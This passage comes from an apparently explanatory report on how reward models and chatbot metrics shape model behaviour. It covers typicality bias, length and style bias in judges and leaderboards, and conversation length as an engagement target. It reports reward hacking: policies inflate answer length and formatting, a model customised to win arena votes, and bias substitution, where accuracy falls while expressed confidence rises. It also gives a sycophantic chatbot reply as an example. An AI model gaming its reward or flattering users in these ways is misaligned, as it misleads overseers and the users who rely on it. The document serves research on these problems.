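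The value of 4 is only an illustration. The estimates of α come from average log-probabilities per token, but the formula needs the log-probability of the whole reply, so 0.57 can't be inserted directly. The formula also predicts that a larger β preserves more variety, whereas Kirk and colleagues saw the opposite. It describes a perfectly optimised policy, and real training evidently involves something more.

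AI labels may have a related bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that language-model judges favour text from their own model family and assign it about twice the probability per token. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, though the paper leaves open whether familiarity is the cause.

Training does not seem to strengthen the taste for predictable text much, at least in small judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini had their models compare 200 pairs of stories at each stage. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. They used only ten prompts, so growth of about 5 points on the most unequal pairs remains possible. Asking which text was more creative gave much worse results. One trained judge chose a story's words in random order over the story itself 87%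 of the time.

A reward model can also reduce variety without favoring typical answers, if it scores equally good answers differently. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Scores from six leading reward models tracked the average rating less closely among answers of similar quality and among answers that raters disagreed on. Some of that drop is expected, because small differences between average ratings are mostly noise, but a policy in training still receives those scores as its reward.

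If the reward model in the example above had no typicality bias but wrongly scored the less common answer 0.2 points higher, then with β at 0.1 the odds of that answer would grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its share would rise from 40% to 83%. Random errors like this would push different developers' models towards different answers, while a shared typicality bias would push them towards the same one.

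### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues also compared 25 language models on 100 open-ended questions based on real users' requests. Each model answered each question 50 times, and a network similar to the one in the summary experiment scored how close the answers were in meaning, where 1 meant identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. For answers from different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

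For comparison, the researchers reported that answers to unrelated questions had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that. They examined pairs of the original models' answers that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a decoding method meant to add variety. So sharing a question explains much of the similarity, but not all of it.

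Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 identify what each one compared time to. A river still appeared in 80.5% of the answers, compared with 90.2% for the original models. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they had chosen in advance, so one should expect lower figures in general.

Nobody knows how many people would also choose a river. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. They tried to collect human answers online, but left out the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

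None of these findings isolates how much the reward model contributes to bland replies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may resemble one another because they share data sources or because developers train them on text that other models wrote. Karouzos and colleagues' results on imitation fit that explanation at least as well as they fit typicality bias.

### Asking for variety

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a prompt meant to recover the lost variety without retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The paper reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as with a direct request, and says the method recovers about two thirds of the untrained model's variety. The gain may not come from the probabilities, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking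 for all the answers, or worse.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five increased variety on most measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that a second language model could classify. But the estimated number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance, and the share of answers that the second model could not classify roughly doubled.

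Prompting has limits as a way to make models choose at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to pick uniformly from several options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. On some tasks, the odds in favor of one option were over a million to one.

### When sameness is a fault

When a question has one right answer, variety in the replies comes mostly from mistakes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained Olmo 3 was right 56% of the time and the Think version 93%, so much of the variety that disappeared was wrong answers. On several tasks, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among acceptable ones. For short programs, only 38% of the loss remained when they compared correct programs alone. For instructions about format and length, 83%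 remained, so the model's acceptable answers had also become less varied. They also cite a 2025 paper by Shypula and colleagues, which found that preference-trained models retain more variety than others when only high-quality outputs are counted.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared models' outputs with the range of answers they were supposed to reproduce, and found that the outputs were sometimes too varied and sometimes not varied enough, depending on the model and the data.

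Karouzos and colleagues report that 16 stories from the untrained model contained about as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones, and that training reduced this to about 2.6. Yet a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Each reader gets a better story, and only someone who compares many readers' stories can see the loss of variety. A reward model scores one reply at a time, so it gives a good story the same high score no matter how often the policy has already produced it.

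Early chatbots gave the same empty reply to many different questions. Preference-trained models answer each question informatively, but they tend to give everyone who asks it much the same answer. Li and colleagues' penalty would do little about this. "Time is a river" is an unlikely reply unless somebody has asked about time, so the formula would score it as specific and leave it ranked first.

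## Do reward models favour longer answers, as some chatbot judges did?

The stock phrases of early neural chatbots were short and bland, and ADEM's developers thought that raters favoured short replies. Within a few years, however, people comparing chatbots side by side favoured longer replies, and many reward models trained on such comparisons gave longer replies higher scores.

### From short to long

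Lowe and colleagues rebalanced ADEM's training data so that a reply's length no longer predicted its score. They sorted the rated replies into bins by length and score, then drew extra examples from some bins. If few of the replies rated 5 were long, for example, ADEM would train on those few more often. The evidence that raters preferred short replies is weak, however, because the paper's correlation of 0.27, as printed, would mean that they preferred long ones.

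By contrast, Smith and colleagues found that people preferred Facebook's BlenderBot, released in 2020, when every reply had to be at least 20 tokens long, though side-by-side judging magnified the effect.

The change probably happened because chatbots became better at finishing a sentence without a mistake. If each word has a 3% chance of being a mistake, a 5-word reply has an 86% chance of containing none and a 20-word reply only 54%, so a judge who dislikes mistakes will tend to favour short replies. If the chance per word falls to 0.1%, the 20-word reply has a 98% chance of containing no mistakes, and the judge can reward it for saying more.

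### How training magnifies a small bonus

Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points for every token, whatever the token contributes. An answer that is 300 tokens longer than an equally good one then scores 0.6 points more. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into a probability of sigmoid(0.6), or about 0.65, so the reward model predicts that 65% of people would choose the longer answer.

That bias is fairly mild, but training a policy on the score will amplify it. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e⁶, or about 400. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, the trained one would write the longer answer 99.8% of the time.

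Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's gain in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by users' votes. RLCD contains dialogue replies that a language model wrote when prompted to be helpful or unhelpful.

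The researchers sorted answers from before and after training into groups of similar length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward within each group. An improvement within a group must come mostly from something other than length. They also trained policies on a reward that ignored the text completely:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

This is highest when the answer has the target length L, and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer than that. As a further check, they had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest.

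| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins over starting model, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is imprecise because the trained policy's answers were so long that few of them fell into the same length group as the starting model's. A stronger KL penalty increased the overlap, and the share rose to 15%.

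The length-only reward did about as well as the learned ones, but not just by making answers longer. On WebGPT, its policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while picking the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy added description instead. Without the penalty, its win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may themselves have favoured longer answers, so the result casts doubt on the evaluation as well as on the reward models.

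The preference data only slightly favoured longer answers, which had won 56% of the WebGPT pairs, 60% of the Stack pairs and 63% of the RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The researchers followed each pair through training and found that the reward models' predictions stayed uncertain for most of them. The predictions that became confident were mostly for pairs where the longer answer had won, and most of the confident errors were on pairs where the shorter answer had won. Length was apparently the easiest pattern to learn, and the models relied on it even where it gave the wrong result.

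### Correcting the leaderboards

Language-model judges had the same weakness. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, has a version of GPT-4 compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a developer could easily exploit this weakness. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself. Asking it to be concise lowered its score to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

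Their remedy is to estimate what the judge would have said if both answers had been the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(chatbot wins) = sigmoid(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψγ)

Here θ is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline, and d is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's. Dividing d by s, the standard deviation of those differences, puts them on a common scale, and tanh makes extra length count for less and less. The last term accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted wins.

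Suppose a chatbot is no better than the baseline, so θ and ψγ are both zero, and φ is 0.6. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, and the chatbot wins 61% of the time. Removing the length term lowers its win rate to 50%.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and moved one older version of GPT-4 up 20 places. Open models that had gone through RLHF dropped the most. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Arena voters like long answers too, so the better match suggests that the GPT-4 judge favoured length more than people did.

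Chatbot Arena soon made a similar adjustment to its human votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, adds four features to the Bradley–Terry formula that ranks the models: the differences between two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

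Length had a coefficient of 0.249, eight times the next largest, which was 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then included part of the effect of length. With all four controls, GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

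### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high score on the Arena, by then called LMArena. The score came from an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had not released, and which ranked second according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of this version's comparisons, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena updated its policies and said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters. The standard Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

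Style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. Ranks exaggerate the difference, because many models' scores were close together, but the four features evidently did not account for most of the customisation's effect. Counting headings and bold passages does not measure emoticons or a cheerful tone. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) describe a further LMArena control for emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and warn that positive answers may also tend to be better.

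### Length bias in 2025 and 2026

People still prefer long answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which users sometimes choose between two models' replies mid-conversation. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth in the ranking. OpenAI's o3, which often replied in plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone. Users also preferred replies that took longer to load, perhaps because they thought the wait meant careful thought.

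The effect depends on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site stopped applying style control by default to models that search the web, because style affected votes on those models differently.

Some reward models now favour longer answers, and others favour shorter ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of about the same length (184 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would rate the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one was padded.

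An older reward model, based on the DeBERTa language model, performed at chance when the answers were of normal length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer reward models were instead more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

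Other results still link higher scores to longer answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard reward model on a recent preference dataset and found a correlation of 0.53 between the model's scores and answer length. The best correction it tested lowered this only to 0.47. But unlike Fein and colleagues' matched answers, a correlation like this doesn't separate bias from a real tendency for longer answers to be better.

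A reward model that favours longer answers can make a policy trained against it write much longer ones. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

Formatting has received less attention. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as separate biases and measures each by how often it appears. These counts usually rise with length, so it is hard to tell which feature a reward model is responding to, as with LMSYS's lists.

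### When the longer answer is better

A longer answer may contain a needed warning, a second example or the steps of a proof. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides a language-model judge's preference into desirability, which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the answer. In this account, length affects the verdict through information mass. If that is right, judges prefer long answers partly because those answers contain more information, a preference many users would share.

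This makes a full correction risky. Suppose longer answers really are better, by 0.001 points per token on average, and a reward model adds an undeserved 0.002. A regression of score on length gives a slope of 0.003, and a developer who subtracts all of it also removes the credit for real quality. An answer with 300 useless extra tokens then goes from 0.6 points ahead of an equally good short answer to 0.3 points behind it, and the reward model predicts that only 43% of people would choose the longer one. If the 300 tokens bring the usual benefit, the longer answer is better than the short one but gets the same score.

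LMSYS acknowledges this problem in its own method. A worked explanation can make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the regression cannot separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of accuracy.

### Remedies compared

Balancing the data, as ADEM did, works only if there is something besides length to learn. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs of answers until, for every size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.55 to about zero. The policy trained with it wrote shorter answers than the starting model did, and still beat the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

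They also tried adding pairs in which the losing answer came from a different question, much as RUBER had used random replies. This reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy, but the trained policies were better than the ordinary one only on Stack.

Explicit length penalties are simple but crude. BLEU's brevity penalty punished short replies, but developers now more often need to penalise long ones. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted points for length during training, the policy failed to learn on two of the three datasets and, on the third, lost to one trained without the penalty.

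Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a less visible side effect of penalising length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a leading reward model and varied the penalty per token. The heaviest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170 and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, while the confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without a length penalty, training changed neither TriviaQA accuracy nor expressed confidence.

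Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. When a developer removes one feature from the reward, the policy exploits another that is correlated with it. Expressions of doubt lengthen an answer, and reward models already tend to penalise them. Fein and colleagues found that prefacing a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, so it may not be the whole explanation.

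A length penalty does not have to be harmful. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales the reward instead of subtracting a fixed amount per token. After training, its version of Qwen3-8B averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before, and its benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Answers first grew longer as they improved, then shrank again. The score shows that keeping answers short did little harm on that benchmark, but a single score would not reveal a change like the one on TriviaQA.

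Several methods try to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Yang and colleagues describe one called ODIN, which splits the output into a quality score and a length score so that training can use the quality score alone. As with their own CausalRM, the preference labels don't specify how to separate the two.

Fein and colleagues get that information from matched answers. They take the reward model's internal vectors for padded correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions, and subtract the average of one group from the average of the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction **p** that mostly represents verbosity, since correctness is the same in both groups. They then remove that direction from the vector **h** of any answer before scoring it:

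**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**

This reduced the bias in the older reward model that gave padded answers higher scores and in the newer ones that gave them lower scores, without lowering accuracy on answers of normal length. When Lamparth and colleagues, a team that includes some of the same researchers, used the corrected scores to choose the best of several answers, results improved for four of the five reward models.

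Their tests also show that the choice of length-matched comparison matters. One published correction estimates the average score of answers of similar length and subtracts it. Over all AlpacaEval answers together, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the correction left the four newer reward models favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. On the mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the accuracy of the answers one of them chose fell by 3.6 points.

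Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a bias correction on the answers a policy produces under it, with at least two different starting models, and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Twelve reported that the policy improved without checking what else changed, and none measured the policy's confidence.

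## Did longer conversations mean better ones?

Dialogue researchers deliberately used conversation length as a measure of quality, whereas developers never meant their reward models to favour long answers. The researchers reasoned that people soon stop talking to a chatbot they don't enjoy. This is plausible for small talk, which users can end whenever they like, but a conversation can also run long because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding the user.

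### The Alexa Prize

Most of the evidence comes from Amazon's university contest. From May 2017, anyone with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat" and talk to one of 15 competing chatbots without knowing which. When the user stopped, Alexa asked them to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with that chatbot again. Ram and colleagues set the teams a goal of 20 minutes of coherent, engaging conversation. The first winner, the University of Washington's Sounding Board, averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds per conversation with a panel of judges.

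Users started over a million conversations during the contest, with an average of 12 turns. Their ratings averaged 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so users disagreed a lot.

Venkatesh and colleagues at Amazon wanted measures that depended less on individual taste, so they used a conversation's number of turns and duration as proxies for engagement. They recognised that misunderstandings could prolong a conversation, but judged from a random sample that this effect was negligible. They also recruited over 2,000 users to rate conversations specifically for how engaging they were. These ratings averaged 2.4, perhaps because people are stricter when told what to look for.

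### Conflicting findings

Amazon combined turns, duration and other measures into one score per chatbot, which had a correlation of 0.66 with user ratings. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because, in the example Venkatesh and colleagues give, one of the score's ten components is the average user rating itself. Median duration alone had a higher correlation with ratings, at 0.81. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (Guo, Metallinou and colleagues, 2018), another Amazon analysis of the 15 chatbots, found a correlation of 0.575 between average conversation length and average rating.

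Teams that studied their own chatbots found a much weaker link between length and rating. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) reported no relationship in conversations with Alana, another 2017 finalist. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (Fang, 2019), a thesis on Sounding Board, noted that no simple measure in earlier work had predicted ratings better than the number of turns. Two papers on 2018 entrants also disagreed. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (2019) concluded that users saw longer conversations as more successful, while *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) reported no correlation.

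| Source | Each data point | Correlation of length with rating |
|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh and colleagues | One chatbot | 0.81 |
| Guo and colleagues | One chatbot | 0.575 |
| *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* | One conversation | 0.18 |
| Fang | One conversation | 0.15 |
| Shalyminov and colleagues | One conversation | 0.11 |
| *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* | One conversation | 0.095 |

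The four teams disagreed mainly about what to call a weak correlation. If length and rating followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.15 would mean the longer of two conversations had the higher rating about 55% of the time. It is fair to call that either the best simple predictor or practically no relationship.

### Comparing chatbots and comparing conversations

The large gap in the table is between the figures for chatbots and those for conversations. Fang attributes it to the level of analysis, which can have a strong effect. Suppose three chatbots have average ratings of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 and average lengths of 10, 12 and 14 turns. Across the chatbots, average rating and average length have a correlation of 1. Suppose also that length and rating are uncorrelated within each chatbot's conversations. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for individual ratings and 25 turns for lengths, about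 what Fang found for Sounding Board, the correlation over all the conversations together is less than 0.01.

The data differ too. Amazon's figures measure whether the chatbots that people talked to for longer also got higher ratings. Each of the four teams studied a single chatbot, so its figures measure only whether people who talked to that chatbot for longer rated it higher.

A contest organiser choosing finalists can use the first answer. But a team wouldn't necessarily improve its ratings by making conversations longer, because a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes may get both longer conversations and better ratings. Amazon's error rate, the share of replies that annotators found incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate, correlated with ratings at −0.88, more strongly than duration did.

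Missing ratings may also hide part of the relationship. Fewer than half of Alana's conversations had a rating, since many users quit without leaving one. If annoyed users quit early, the data lack many of the short, bad conversations that would have strengthened the correlation.

Ratings may also rise with conversation length only up to a point. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) reports that ratings of Stanford's chatbot Chirpy Cardinal rose with the number of turns and then fell. The paper suggests that the chatbot may have run out of new things to say.

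### More turns of every kind

Fang warned that judging chatbots only by the number of turns or the duration of a conversation could encourage redundant replies that annoy users, and his data support this warning. He labelled each turn by what the user or chatbot was doing, then compared the ratings with the number of turns of each type and their share of the conversation.

| Kind of turn | Correlation of number with rating | Correlation of share with rating |
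|---|---|---|
| User goes along without a negative reaction | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| User rejects a proposed topic | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| User shows no interest in the content | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Chatbot negotiates what to talk about | 0.09 | −0.10 |

Long conversations contain more of everything, including rejections and bored replies. Counting these turns therefore makes them look harmless or even good, but conversations in which they make up a larger share of the turns tend to get lower ratings. Similarly, Shalyminov and colleagues found that longer conversations had more turns in which users said something positive about the chatbot (a correlation of 0.67), but also more in which they said something negative (0.49).

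They nevertheless used length to train a model that chose among candidate replies, because every conversation has a length and most had no rating. First they removed the longest 5% of conversations, some of which were long only because users kept repeating themselves. With the same amount of data, the model trained on length picked a reply that a user had praised over a random one 82.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the model trained on ratings. With more data, the length-trained model reached 87%. Length evidently contains some useful information, although telling a praised reply from a random one is an easy test.

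*Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (2021) makes a different case for length. Its models explained 86% of the variation in the length of conversations with Athena, a later Alexa Prize finalist, but only 13.5% of the variation in ratings. The paper suggests that length may therefore be the more reliable indicator of quality, but being easy to predict doesn't make length a good measure of quality.

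By then the contest explicitly rewarded both length and ratings. In *Athena 2.0* (2021), the team scored each topic by multiplying the number of utterances in each conversation by its rating, then adding up the results. A 40-utterance conversation rated two stars would therefore earn 80 points, the same as a 16-utterance conversation rated five.

### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft made length the main target for XiaoIce, a companion chatbot launched in China in 2014 with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures the chatbot's success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a session, and by the number of active users.

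XiaoIce's CPS rose from 5 for the first version to 23 for the fourth, in 2016. Zhou and colleagues report a CPS of 1 to 3 for digital assistants, 14.6 for the Alexa Prize chatbots of 2018 and 9 for conversations between people. The human figure is a reason for caution in treating CPS as a measure of quality, because XiaoIce's higher score could mean either that it was a much better conversationalist than a person or that people end conversations for reasons other than quality.

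The designers knew that a chatbot could inflate CPS with bland questions such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", so they averaged it over millions of users and a long period, typically one to six months. They argued that a chatbot that always gives bland replies may prolong a single session, but few people will want to talk to it again, so both CPS and the number of users will fall in the long run.

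The argument works for the number of users, but not necessarily for CPS. Suppose 1,000 people each talk to a chatbot ten times in six months, for 10 turns each time, so its CPS is 10. The developers then add bland questions that stretch every session to 15 turns, and half of the users leave after their first session. The number of sessions falls from 10,000 to 5,500, and the total number of turns from 100,000 to 82,500. Yet CPS rises to 15, because people who leave have no later sessions to bring down the average. CPS would fall only if the remaining users also began to cut their sessions short.

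XiaoIce's record shows how little we can learn from conversation-turns per session (CPS). XiaoIce's CPS stayed at 23 from the fourth version to the sixth, while active users grew from 150 million to 660 million. Zhou and colleagues explain that new task-completion skills shortened sessions while better conversation lengthened them.

They also acknowledge that longer sessions can be bad for users, and warn that people might become addicted. One conversation lasted more than 29 hours and 7,151 turns. Microsoft limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health. Averaging CPS over six months would not expose addiction, since an addicted user keeps coming back and keeps CPS high.

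### Did Zo's most talkative users come back?

Zo was a North American chatbot that Microsoft built on XiaoIce's technology and ran from 2016 to 2019. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), Brinkman and Grudin studied the complete logs of 2,000 users. They counted a user's message and Zo's reply as one exchange, and counted a new session as starting whenever the user had been silent for more than 30 minutes.

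The 10% of users with the most exchanges per session (CPS) had fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. This casts doubt on the idea that a high CPS indicates a lasting relationship. Someone who talked to Zo once for 60 exchanges would have a CPS of 60, while someone who came back 12 times for 15 exchanges each would have a CPS of only 15, despite talking three times as much in total.

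Part of the pattern may be a statistical accident. One unusually long conversation gives a user with a single session a very high average, while a frequent user's long and short sessions even out. The users with the highest averages would tend to have few sessions even if length had no effect on whether people returned. This can't explain why the most frequent visitors had shorter sessions than average. But people who return often may need less time on each visit, and a long conversation with a pause of more than half an hour is counted as two shorter sessions.

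The researchers also sorted users by their apparent motive.

| Apparent motive | Sessions per user | Exchanges per session |
|---|---|---|
| Playing at having a girlfriend | 10.2 | 40.4 |
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| Testing what Zo could do | 3.4 | 21.1 |
| Trolling | 4.7 | 18.9 |
| Conversation for its own sake | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| Games and other skills | 3.3 | 7.5 |

The first two groups talked for a long time and came back, so long sessions do not always drive people away. But trolls, who were trying to make Zo say something offensive, had slightly longer sessions than people who just wanted to chat. A developer who looked only at CPS would have counted the trolls as more satisfied.

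Brinkman and Grudin stress that their data are correlational. Nobody changed Zo's replies to test the effect of longer sessions, so the study doesn't directly test the claim that bland questions fail in the long run. It does show that session length and return visits can give opposite results, so a developer has to measure both.

### When the better chatbot says less

Counting turns is especially misleading when the user wants something done. Suppose someone's printer has stopped working. Chatbot A asks which light is flashing and gives the right fix in its second turn. Chatbot B asks about the model, the cable and the paper one at a time, suggests several things that don't help, and gives the same fix in its eighth turn. Counting turns would rank B higher, even though users rate A five stars and B three, and bring A six problems a month and B two.

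| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 5 | 3 |
| Sessions per month | 6 | 2 |
| Turns per session | 2 | 8 |
| Turns per month | 12 | 16 |
| Rating × turns, per session | 10 | 24 |

B scores higher on every measure that counts turns, even though users prefer A and go to it three times as often. Averaging over a longer period wouldn't change this, because A would still need two turns and B eight. Zhou and colleagues made the same point about XiaoIce's task skills, which lower CPS because they are efficient.

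People's use of ChatGPT fits this example better than it fits the theory behind the Alexa Prize. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 25 college students reported what they had wanted from a conversation and whether they got it. Among the 194 conversations analysed, 30% of those with several turns failed, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user turns and successful ones 3.1. Length may not have caused the failures, because harder tasks take more turns and the students chose which conversations to report. Even so, a developer who treated extra turns as a sign of satisfaction would have been wrong about many of these users.

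*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which tested how language models handle customer complaints, also found that neither more turns nor longer replies necessarily meant more progress towards a solution.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success. The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Chatbot A would beat chatbot B on return visits. But if B's fix stopped working overnight, its user might come back the next morning, and that would also count as a return visit.

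## What happens when users' engagement or approval becomes the reward?

Microsoft judged XiaoIce by the length of its conversations, and Amazon used a similar measure in the Alexa Prize. A developer can go further and train a chatbot on its users' behaviour, which is easy to record and covers far more conversations than paid labellers could read.

Users provide three kinds of signal. Time spent covers message count, session length and whether the user comes back. Momentary approval is a reaction to a single reply, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Later endorsement is the user's opinion of the conversation once they know how things turned out.

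Time spent, immediate approval and later endorsement can give different scores to the same reply. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are about to quit their job, and the chatbot cheers them on. The user hearts the reply and spends an hour excitedly planning with the chatbot, but a month later wishes it had asked how they would pay rent. The reply would score well on time spent and immediate approval but poorly on later endorsement.

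### Signs of enjoyment

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) derived a reward from what users typed. They recorded 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, then scored each exchange on the user's mood, the length of the conversation, the number of words the user typed and the number of times the user wrote "ha". They also gave the chatbot points for asking questions and echoing what the user said, as good listeners do. New chatbots learned from these recordings without talking to anyone during training.

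A chatbot trained without a KL penalty, which discourages drifting from the starting model, learned to ask a question and use the maximum of 30 tokens in every turn. Much of what it wrote was nonsense, such as "where did you say to me?" Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote plausible English and became more cheerful, polite and supportive. Online workers rated the best of them 2.60 out of 7 for quality, compared with 1.87 for the chatbot trained without the penalty.

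The penalty kept the language sensible. The trained chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the model they started from, but their quality ratings were no better. Jaques and colleagues concluded that the rewards did not fully cover what makes a good conversation.

They also trained separate chatbots, each on a single signal. Workers' ratings on five scales added up to 15.4 out of 35 for the chatbot trained on users' mood, 13.6 for the one trained on conversation length and 13.0 for the one trained on users' explicit votes. The margins of error were 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the order is uncertain. Users rarely voted, so the chatbot trained on votes had little to learn from.

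### Chai's live experiments

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour.

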